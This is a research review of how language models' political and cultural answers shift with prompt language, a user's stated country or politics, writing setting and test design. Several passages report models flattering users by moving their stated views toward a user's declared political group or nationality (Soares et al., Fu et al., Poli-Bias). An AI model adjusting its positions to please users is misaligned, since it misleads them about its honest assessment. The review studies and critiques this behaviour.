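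Bladon and Bent suggest testing models whose developers release a version after each stage of training, as OLMo's developer does. If a Chinese company did this, researchers could see whether refusals about China first appear after training on example answers, after training on ratings, or after a later safety stage. They would still need the company's instructions to know whether it added those refusals to obey the law, to please its customers, or by accident while training the model for something else.

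## How the language of a question changes the answer

A model can answer the same political question differently in different languages. When researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, the language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation in slant as the choice of model. It is less clear whether these shifts follow the values of the people who speak each language. The shifts partly match public opinion on the war in Ukraine, but a broader comparison with the World Values Survey found no match.

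### Why the language matters

When a prompt is in Russian, the most likely next words are also Russian, and the model learned how those words go together mostly from Russian text. What it learns in one language carries over only partly to others, as Waight and colleagues found with scripted Chinese news.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages who was behind 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. When asked about the invention of radio, the models mentioned Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours with an annual Radio Day, in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% of answers in the other languages. They mentioned Guglielmo Marconi almost every time in every language. Overall, the odds of an inventor being mentioned were 80% higher when the question was in the language of the inventor's country, so a name that would otherwise appear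 in half the answers would appear in about 64% of them.

The effect may arise because Russians write more about Popov. It hardly shrank when the researchers accounted for the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in each language, which is some evidence against this explanation, but one encyclopedia is a poor measure of everything written in a language.

Words can also have different associations. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) measures these with a program that gives each word a position based on the words that usually appear near it. Researchers then check whether "democracy" is closer to "stability" or to "chaos". The paper compares two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, because what a model learns about democracy from Chinese text may depend on the text's source. Welzel found that people also disagree about what "democracy" means, so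 they may understand even a correctly translated question differently.

### Disputed territories

Territorial disputes make language differences easy to see because rival claimants often speak different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) asks multiple-choice questions about 251 disputes, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. Each question is asked in English and in the claimants' languages, for a total of 49 languages across the dataset.

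Where one country clearly controlled the territory, GPT-4 named that country 77% of the time in its own language and 63% of the time in the other claimants' languages. But the language did not change every answer:

| Territory | Languages | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Russian, Ukrainian | Russia in Russian, Ukraine in Ukrainian |
| Taiwan | Simplified and traditional Chinese | Republic of China (Taiwan) in both |
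| Golan Heights | Hebrew, Arabic | Israel in both |

GPT-4 usually added a note about the rival claim or international recognition, so the two Crimea answers were closer than they appear in the table.

A model does not always side with the country whose language it is using. When *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested GPT-4o on who owns the Spratly Islands, the model answered "PRC" in Chinese and "Vietnam" in Vietnamese, English, Malay and Tagalog, even though Malaysia and the Philippines also claim some of the islands.

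Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 newer models ten questions about Taiwan in English and traditional Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided Beijing's official phrases. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, and Ko takes this gap as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China, could also explain the gap if they led the model to draw more on Taiwanese text.

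The study reports that 15 of the 17 models differed between languages, but in its own results at least four models had the same score in both. It used only ten questions, and its scorer takes a side in the dispute, so it is better evidence about particular answers than about how common such differences are.

### Measuring the slant of a passage

Multiple-choice questions can't detect smaller shifts in how a model writes about a subject. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) therefore uses about 74,000 short passages written by 11 models, on topics ranging from democracy and immigration to public transport. The models came from nine developers in the United States, Canada, France, China and South Korea.

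For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. One prompt was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." Replacing "supporting" with "opposing" or "regarding" asks for the other two kinds. The researchers then scored the neutral passages in four steps:

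1. They used an embedding model, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists.
2. They trained a simple classifier to tell that model's passages for the position from its passages against it, in that language.
3. They applied the classifier to the neutral passages. If *p* is the probability it gives to "for", the score is 2*p* − 1, which runs from −1 (against) to +1 (for). A passage with *p* = 0.7 scores 0.4.
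4. They repeated this with two other embedding models, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. The average for the ten passages is the neutral point.

The method compares a model's neutral Greek passages only with the cases the same model made for and against immigration in Greek, so nobody has to decide what a neutral article on the subject should say.

The drawback is that each language has its own scale. If a model's case against immigration were full of caveats in Greek but forceful in English, the Greek case would read more like a neutral passage. The neutral point could then move towards "against" in Greek, even if the neutral passages had the same content in both languages. Models did add more caveats to the case against than to the case for, and the size of this gap varied between languages. A shift in the neutral point could therefore come from differences in the neutral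 passages, the arguments, or both.

The scores agree only moderately with human judgement. Three people rated passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, and the correlation between their ratings and the scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. Two people's ratings of the same English passages had a correlation of 0.64. Agreement was better for averages over a whole topic, from 0.51 to 0.77.

### Language, model and wording

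Amayuelas and colleagues divided the variance of the scores among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of the systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Passages with the same model, language and topic | 88.0% | not included |

The first three rows are the systematic part, and together they account for only 12% of all variance. The other 88% is variation among the ten neutral passages within each combination. Little of this variation came from randomness in how models pick words, because it hardly changed when five of the models always picked the most likely word. Differences in wording among the ten prompts mattered far more than the language. If someone asks one question in Thai and another in English and the answers slant differently,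 the wording is more likely than the language to be the cause.

Averaging over ten passages makes the smaller pattern visible because it cuts the variance to a tenth. The 88% falls to 8.8%, which is less than the systematic part. Ten passages are still too few to say much about a single model in one language on one topic, so the findings are reliable only when averaged over models.

Language on its own accounts for just 1.0 of the 7.4 percentage points. The rest comes from its combination with topic, as these average neutral points show. Positive numbers are closer to the case for, negative numbers closer to the case against, and 0 is the average of all 16 languages on that topic:

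| Topic | Arabic | English | Japanese | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.71 | +0.52 | −0.96 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Immigration | +0.43 | −0.45 | −0.18 | −0.32 | +0.24 |
| Public transport | +0.06 | −0.23 | +0.18 | +0.81 | −0.42 |
| Renewable energy | +0.14 | −0.17 | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

English passages were well towards the "for" side on democracy but towards the "against" side on immigration, so no single correction for English would remove the difference. The share of variation due to language ranged from 2.8% for renewable energy to just over 11% for gender and democracy. The researchers had expected language to matter more for topics that involve values than for technical ones, but found no clear difference between the two. One of the larger gaps was between Chinese and Portuguese on public transport, and it ran in the same direction in all 11 models.

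The models also had much in common on other topics. The average pattern of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. The models may have been similar because they learned from similar text in each language, or because they received the same prompts. The researchers assembled these prompts from 1,770 short phrases that another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had translated from English. If the Thai word for "regarding" sounded slightly critical, for example, it could have shifted every model's Thai passages in the same way.

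The researchers compared synonyms within a language to see how much such details matter. Swapping one synonym for another moved the neutral point by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Translation could therefore explain a good part of the language effect, but probably not all of it. A second, independent set of translations would help settle this. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares five models in three languages, also warns against treating such differences as a pure effect of language.

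### Uneven help on gender, immigration and climate change

Amayuelas and colleagues also checked whether models argue both sides equally willingly. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare 12,318 pairs of passages, one for and one against. It judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. In those pairs, the model being tested gave more help to the "for" side about 11 times as often as to the "against" side.

The problem was worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other 11 topics. A model asked for the case against gender policies, migration or environmental policies might list the arguments and then rebut each one, or write a balanced article instead. All 11 models did worse on these three topics, and in every language they added more caveats to the case against. Switching language or model would therefore not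 remove this lean, although its size varied.

The exact percentage depends on which model judges the answers. On a smaller set of pairs, GPT-5.4-mini rated 97% even-handed and Gemini 86%. The researchers read 12 pairs where the two disagreed and agreed with Gemini on 11, because GPT-5.4-mini had accepted long answers that didn't make the requested case.

### Do the shifts match what speakers value?

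If models pick up a culture's values along with its language, the neutral points should correlate with speakers' survey answers. Amayuelas and colleagues found suitable World Values Survey questions for 11 of the 14 topics. They averaged the answers within each country, then combined the countries for each language, weighting each country by its number of native speakers. The correlation between neutral points and survey scores was not statistically significant for any of the 11 topics.

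Sixteen languages are too few to rule out a link, and a moderate one could easily go unnoticed. With this few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant in a single test. Testing 11 topics at once requires a stricter threshold, and if only one topic really matched, its correlation would have to reach about 0.67.

The comparison is also indirect. The Arabic score combines countries with quite different politics, and the Spanish one combines Spain with much of Latin America. A neutral point also doesn't measure support. Neutral passages about democracy were closest to the case for democracy in Arabic and furthest from that case in Japanese, but this doesn't show whether Arabs want democracy more than Japanese people do. The researchers also tested whether languages cluster by the "civilisations" into which the political scientist Samuel Huntington divided the world, and found no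 more agreement than chance would produce. Spanish and Russian had the most similar patterns.

A test with more languages and a narrower subject did find a match. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Half the statements took Russia's side, for instance on its claim to Crimea, and half took Ukraine's. The measure was

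balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements,

on a scale from −100 to 100. The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts: −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Across 35 countries, the balance in a country's official languages had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably. Countries whose languages had a more pro-Ukrainian balance also gave Ukraine more aid and supported it more often in United Nations votes.

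Some of this pattern could come from models knowing some languages poorly. If they agree and disagree less firmly in those languages, the balance moves towards zero, which counts as more pro-Russian. The balance was closest to zero in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. This is less of a problem for the comparison with opinion surveys, which mostly cover countries with widely written languages, so the match with public opinion is more convincing than the worldwide map.

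Even there, the answers may differ between languages for reasons other than culture. People's views of Russia depend on alliances, news coverage and propaganda as well as on lasting values, and Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have reached the models through their training text. Answers in Mandarin were also slightly more favourable to Russia than answers in Russian, which shows that a model doesn't simply repeat the position of the country where a language is mainly spoken.

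### Language or developer?

Buyl and colleagues found that models' descriptions of political figures varied with both the developer's region and the language of the prompt. Other studies disagree about which matters more. Pan and Xu asked models about Chinese politics and found much larger differences between Chinese and American models than between Chinese and English prompts, while *Clash of Languages* found that language mattered more than the model.

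The two studies seem to conflict mainly because they measured different behaviour. Pan and Xu found the clearest differences in refusals, whereas the neutral point measures the slant of passages that a model wrote. A developer can train a model to decline a subject, and the model may then decline it in every language. Few developers are likely to have set a target for how an article about public transport should lean in Portuguese, so Portuguese text has more room to influence the slant. Only about 1% of the responses that Amayuelas and colleagues collected were refusals, and leaving out the combinations that contained them raised the language share of the systematic part from 62% to 69.5%.

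The neutral point can also miss some of a developer's influence. If post-training made all of a model's passages about a government more favourable by the same amount, both ends of the scale would shift with the neutral passages, and the neutral point would not change. In addition, none of the 14 topics was about a particular country, and only two of the models were Chinese.

Developers can strongly affect how their models answer questions about the developer's own country, even when the models don't refuse to answer. Bladon and Bent made models choose between countries in three languages, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China in all of them. It scored +2.91 in English, +1.92 in Chinese and about +0.9 in French, where 0 is neutral. Prompting in Chinese moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China and two away from it, a split that could easily be due to chance. The model from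 the French company Mistral scored −1.46 on France in English and +0.45 in French, but the size of this change is uncertain because the model gave very little probability to either permitted answer in English.

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested Korean, Chinese, Japanese and American models on two kinds of question. The first kind asked for facts about "your country", such as its dialling code. The language of the question usually affected these answers more than the model's training did. When asked in Korean, the Chinese model Qwen gave the Korean answer to 39% of these questions and the Chinese answer to 13%, by human assessment. The second kind covered four East Asian disputes, such as whether the islands called Dokdo in Korean and Takeshima in Japanese belong to South Korea or Japan. On these, the model's training mattered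 more, especially when its home country was involved. This result is rough, because there were only 16 such questions per language, but it fits the idea that developers influence answers most on questions about their own country.

A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict its political positions. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' positions on United Nations resolutions with the votes of the Security Council's five permanent members. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were further from the United States than from any of the other four, and DeepSeek was closest to France. This may be because models tend to endorse the humanitarian language of such resolutions, while governments also consider their own interests. The test used a single English prompt, so it can't show whether DeepSeek would have been closer to China if prompted in Chinese.

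## How a user's stated country and the setting of use change the answer

Language is only one clue to where a user comes from. Users can also name their country, and researchers or developers can ask a model to answer as someone from that country would. Most of the models tested came closest to a country's survey results when asked to predict what its people would say. Telling a model where the user is from helped much less. Models also change their answers when they have information about a user's politics, and when the same choice comes up while they are writing a news article or video script.

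### Four ways to ask

Suppose someone asks a model whether freedom or security matters more. The question can mention Kenya in three ways, or not at all:

| Added to the question | What the answer should show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model's default answer |
| "I am from Kenya." | How the model answers a Kenyan user |
| "Answer as if you are from Kenya." | How the model plays a Kenyan |
| "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | What the model predicts about Kenyans |

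These wordings come from *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026). On a question of fact, such as whether a 20-year-old American is old enough to drive, all four should get the same answer. On a question of values, a user who chooses either of the last two is asking for a Kenyan's view, but "I am from Kenya" contains no request. A model could ignore it, use it as background, or treat it as a hint about which answer the user would like.

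Users may also reveal their country without meaning to affect the answer. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) points out that personal details can reach a model through account settings or its memory of earlier conversations.

### Which wording comes closest to the survey?

In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues tried all four wordings on four models. They used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic and Egypt. They scored each prompt by how much closer it brought the model to the survey:

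improvement = *d*(default answer in English, survey) − *d*(answer to the prompt, survey),

where *d* is a distance from 0 to 1. Suppose 80% of a country's respondents answer "yes" to a question and the model's default answer is "no". The distance is 0.8. If the prompt changes the answer to "yes", the distance falls to 0.2 and the improvement is 0.6.

These are the average improvements. All the prompts were in the country's language, and the first column covers everyone who took the survey in that language:

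| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking models to predict a population's views worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. This fits the finding by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto that models describe a group's opinions better than they reproduce them. A model's accuracy in predicting Kenyans' views is therefore weak evidence of how it will answer a Kenyan user. GPT-5.4's answers moved ten times as far towards the survey results when it predicted a population's views as when the user only named a country.

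The default answers were on average 0.31 to 0.37 away from the survey results, so even the best prompts removed only about a fifth of the distance. Some of the distance was unavoidable because each model gave one answer per question and prompt, and no single answer can match a divided population. In the example above, the smallest possible distance is 0.2.

The prompts helped most for countries whose values differ clearly from the models' defaults. Prediction improved the results of GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen most for Jordan, and there were also good gains for Egypt, India, China and Kenya. For the United States, Canada and Britain, it barely helped GPT-5.4 and made Qwen worse. The models seem to capture large differences between countries but handle small ones badly.

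Results varied similarly by topic. Predictions improved most on religion and on two questions that directly concern political priorities: freedom versus security, and the environment versus economic growth. The models did worse on trust in institutions, the fairness of elections and what democracy requires. GPT-5.4, for example, greatly overestimated institutional trust in India and underestimated it in China. Gemini's scores warrant some caution because it often refused to answer, especially in Arabic, and gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

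### Personal advice for users from ten countries

People more often ask a chatbot for advice than for answers to a survey. In April 2026, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a student hates the degree course that their parents chose and borrowed money to pay for. The audit had four conditions, shown here for India:

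| | No country | "I am from India." |
|---|---|---|
| English | Condition 1 | Condition 4 |
| Hindi | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |

Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). To measure the effect of the country label, Jeripity Venkata compared conditions 4 and 1 using Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average score with the label − average score without it) / *s*,

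where *s* is the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a condition. A *d* of −0.5 means that the label made the average answer half a standard deviation more collectivist.

| Model | Effect of the label (*d*) | 95% interval | Change from English to the user's language, with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.211 | −1.86 to −0.72 | +0.139 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.613 | −1.28 to −0.06 | +0.094 points |
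| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.546 | −1.35 to 0.13 | −0.144 points |

If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen answer with the label would be more collectivist than a randomly chosen one without it about 80% of the time for Gemini and 65% for Claude. Claude's interval includes zero, so the label's effect on its answers is uncertain.

The estimated label effects may also be too large. Condition 1 had only ten answers per model, and the instructions to the scoring models named the user's country as the United States for condition 1 and as India, Nigeria and so on for the rest. A scoring model might therefore have rated identical advice as more collectivist because it was for an Indian user. Scoring the same answers again without the country would show how much naming it changed the scores.

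The language comparison in the last column avoids this problem because the country stayed the same. When the user had stated a country, switching to that country's language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Both changes were statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The prompts were also machine translations. With no country stated, the local language seemed to make all three models more collectivist, but that comparison again depends on the ten American answers.

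The effect of language may therefore depend on identity. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives another example, in which Qwen-2.5 showed no clear differences between languages with neutral prompts, but did when the researchers gave it certain Argentine political identities, such as *peronista*.

The audit's best-known result is that the models gave more individualist advice than local values would predict, especially for Nigeria, but more collectivist advice than expected for Japan. This result is much less reliable, because the audit seems to have used the wrong survey questions. It treats question 45 as a measure of attitudes to divorce and question 75 as a measure of gender roles, but Wedgwood and colleagues list them under traditional authority and trust in institutions, respectively. The mistake would not affect the comparisons between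 conditions, because they use only the advice scores.

### Are the models deferring to the user?

Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's behaviour as "sycophancy to stated identity", where sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear. Jeripity Venkata argues that GPT-5.4 responded to the country a user claimed but not to the language the user wrote in. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because GPT-5.4's language effect was two thirds the size of Gemini's and the audit was too small to show that one was real and the other wasn't.

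A change in advice isn't necessarily flattery either. In one dilemma, a woman's husband and both families want her to give up her career. The risks of refusing may differ between Delhi and Berlin, and a good adviser would take that into account. Flattery is easier to recognise when the user's country should make no difference to the answer.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on seven models from the United States, Europe and China. It asked them for legal analyses of invented attacks by one real country on another, with the user presented as a law student from either the attacking country or the country under attack. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of the pairs of answers favoured the user's country and 7% to 23% went against it. Only one model, a version of Qwen3.5, favoured the user's country by a statistically significant margin overall. Nationality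 often changed the answers, but in most models the changes did not consistently favour the user's country, so a change alone is not enough to establish deference. The study didn't include the audit's three models, so it can't rule out deference in them.

Stating a political identity has a much clearer effect. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, studied 21 models using 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. The models rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They did so with no information about the user, then after a system prompt had identified the user as left-wing or right-wing. The researchers calculated

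position = average of (rating of right-wing statement − rating of left-wing statement),

which runs from −4 to +4. A model that agrees with the right-wing statement (+1) and disagrees with the left-wing one (−1) scores +2 on that pair.

All 21 models moved towards the user's political side. Without information about the user, all but one leaned left, but most of those leaned right when the user was right-wing. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models, so a single left–right score for a model leaves out much of its behaviour. The models moved most on the economy and security and least on democratic institutions and corruption.

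A small shift doesn't always mean that a model has consistent views. Llama-3.1-8B was among the most stable models, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was, and a model that agrees equally with both sides always scores 0. The system prompt contained only the user's politics, which may have made the models more likely to use that information.

A user's identity and opinions can also have separate effects on a model's answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models news items on American policy issues and asked for their views. The prompts described the user as a member of a political group, had the user argue for one side, or did both. The group description alone moved every model towards that group's usual position. But the models that moved most in response to a group tended to move least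 in response to an opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the group's position but away from opinions that users stated, so a test that used only stated opinions would have missed its main weakness, which was adapting to the user's group.

The American groups had names such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and the descriptions included their politics. "I am from Brazil" reveals far less about someone's views, which may be why nationality has weaker and less consistent effects.

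### What happens to people who differ from their group?

A model that assumes users share their group's typical views will be wrong about many of them. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and seven models. The models answered 55 of the survey's questions under three conditions. They were given no information about the person, a profile of the person's age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent, or an invented conversation about careers or investments with a user who fitted that profile.

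The researchers first measured how well a model's pattern of answers correlated with the person's own. They then checked whether the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the group's typical answers. Halina, the retired steelworker who opposes abortion and wants state-owned industry, might answer 1 and 9 on two ten-point questions, while the typical answers in her age group are 5 and 5. Her distance from the group is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. If the model answers 4 and 6 for her, its distance is only about 1.4, so it has made her look more typical than she is. If another random member of the group took the model's place, their answers would be closer to the typical ones than the person's own about half the time.

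| Model | Match without profile | Match with profile | Pulled towards group, profile | Pulled towards group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, including the first three here. These five also pulled people's answers towards those of their groups more often than they would have with randomly assigned groups, so they weren't just giving moderate answers to everyone. The result is flattening, the loss of variety within a group. The smaller Qwen model also showed flattening, even though the profile made its answers less accurate.

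Some flattening is unavoidable, because if all you know about Halina is her age, schooling and continent, the typical answer for similar people is a sensible guess. The results show that this guessing can go unnoticed when a model matches the average well, but they don't show that the models failed to use better information about her.

Zhong and colleagues recommend that personal assistants rely on past conversations more than on demographic labels, because conversations reduced the pull towards the group's answers in all seven models. But a weaker pull doesn't show that the answers fit the person better, since random answers would also be far from the group's. After a conversation, GPT-5.1's match was 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both lower than when it had no information about the user. Conversations about political or moral questions might work better, but the study didn't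 test them.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

The setting can also change a model's answers, even when the prompt contains no information about the user. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models choose between pairs of countries in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog (video diary) script. The models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which country has cooler people or which is more democratic. They compared each pair 20 times in both orders.

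The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and question, and the countries' results differed significantly between the two settings in 37% of these 300 comparisons. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B alone was also 37%, but rewording that model's prompt without changing the setting made a significant difference in only 10% of comparisons. The setting therefore had a much larger effect than ordinary variation in wording.

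The setting also changed how models treated rich and poor countries. The researchers subtracted the average rank of seven richer countries (the "Global North") from the average rank of eight poorer ones, so a positive gap favours the richer group. On matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 2.7 places with the bare question and 0.7 in a vlog. All five models were more favourable to poorer countries in vlogs than on average across the settings, and less favourable with the bare question. Researchers who use only bare questions would therefore overestimate how much these models favour rich countries in other kinds of writing.

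In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including money, saving animals, and saving a life or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions. The overall order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The order of the human-life outcomes was less stable in some models. Between the two settings that differed most, the correlation was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B and 0.59 for Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The region whose people Qwen ranks first can therefore depend on the kind of text it is writing. Claude's order was stable here even though its country rankings varied the most of the five models.

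The researchers also estimated a score for how strongly each model preferred each outcome, and used the ratio of two scores as an exchange rate. If saving one life scores 6 and a sum of money scores 2, the life is worth three times as much as the money. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates exaggerates the difference, because random error alone would produce some gap. Between two settings, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

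These experiments can't show whether the setting changes the model's own preferences or its guess about what the user expects. A vlog script is in the user's voice, so a model may choose what it thinks a vlogger would say. The setting would then work much like "Answer as if you are from Kenya", except that nobody has told the model whom to play.

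## How reliable the tests of models' cultural values are

A model's answers to a value survey can change when researchers reverse the options or replace one word. They may also differ from what the model writes when it has no options to choose from. A program that scores this free text may treat Chinese names as evidence of Chinese values. Some countries also have no shared view for a model to match. Researchers have found evidence of all these problems. Large differences between models often remain after researchers check for them, but small differences and exact measurements of how far a model's values are from a country's are much less reliable.

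### Option order, wording and answer format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' poll collection. Each question had a four-point answer scale. The researchers varied whether the scale ran up or down and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the answer, neither of which should matter.

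Listing the answer options in reverse significantly changed the answers of all five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. One step on a four-point question equals 0.33 on this scale, so a model that moved one step on about a third of the questions would reach 0.114. Two studies of the same model could therefore match it to different countries just because one of them reversed the options.

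*GYROval*, a 2026 benchmark by Alexander Didenko and colleagues, reviews the likely causes of unreliable results. Some models favour particular option letters. On 1,000 questions with a balanced answer key, the older model LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. Models also tend to agree with statements regardless of what they say. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires that included statements with opposite meanings. People who agree with one kind usually disagree with the other, so their scores on the two had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. A model that tends to agree with every statement will score high on tradition if most of the statements praise tradition.

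Asking each question with the answer options in both orders and averaging the results largely cancels a model's preference for one position. Including equal numbers of opposite statements largely cancels its tendency to agree. The effects of wording are harder to remove because there is no complete list of ways to ask a question.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave two models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. They tried ten wordings of the request before each statement and left the rest of the test unchanged. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This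 shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Yet both models stayed on the libertarian left with all ten wordings, so their general direction was much more stable than their exact position.

Translation is another source of error. Amayuelas and colleagues compared 16 languages using prompts that contained 1,770 translated phrases. To check these, they had two programs turn the phrases back into English and another model rate whether the meaning had survived. Two kinds of check both flagged 124 phrases, 36 of them as severe problems. Those 36 were only 2% of the total, but just two phrases per language were specific to climate change, so a single bad phrase could affect the whole topic.

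Even with the same questions, results depend on how the model produces its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 World Values Survey questions. The models either replied with a number straight away or explained their reasoning first. They also either always picked the most likely next word or sampled at random from the likely ones. Libovický then averaged the squared differences between the model's answers and a country's average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. These are the models' distances from American respondents:

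| Model | Number only, most likely | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, most likely | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

When Mistral reasoned before answering, it was either about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or nearly three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians, depending on the sampled version. The models' ranking also changed, with EuroLLM second in one version and last in the other.

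Sampling reduced the distance in all eight comparisons. Part of the reduction is arithmetic, since the average of many varied answers is less extreme than a single answer. But users normally get sampled answers, so sampling is the more realistic test. Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples and having the model reason before it answers. Tao and colleagues based their map on only the most likely answers, which may have exaggerated the models' distance from some countries.

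### Survey answers compared with writing and decisions

Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had pressed models to pick an option. When the researchers removed this pressure, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked one, and even the model that picked most often gave no valid choice about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 were refusals. The models' positions changed again when they could write freely. The researchers recommend testing models in the way people will use them, and limiting conclusions to that use.

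Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference it wouldn't otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues report that that study's main findings did not hold when a model could say it was indifferent. A chatbot seldom has to choose between political goals, so its forced answer may be a poor guide to what it would say in an ordinary conversation.

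Evidence conflicts on how well the two kinds of test agree. According to *GYROval*, a study called STONIC compared models' answers to Schwartz's 40 descriptions of people with what the same models wrote about concrete situations. The median correlation between the resulting value rankings was 0.04, though it came from only 14 comparisons. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task. Low correlations of this kind also occur in people, whose values predict single acts only weakly. The 8% of variation that values explained in European votes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The STONIC result is more worrying because the study compared two measures of the same values.

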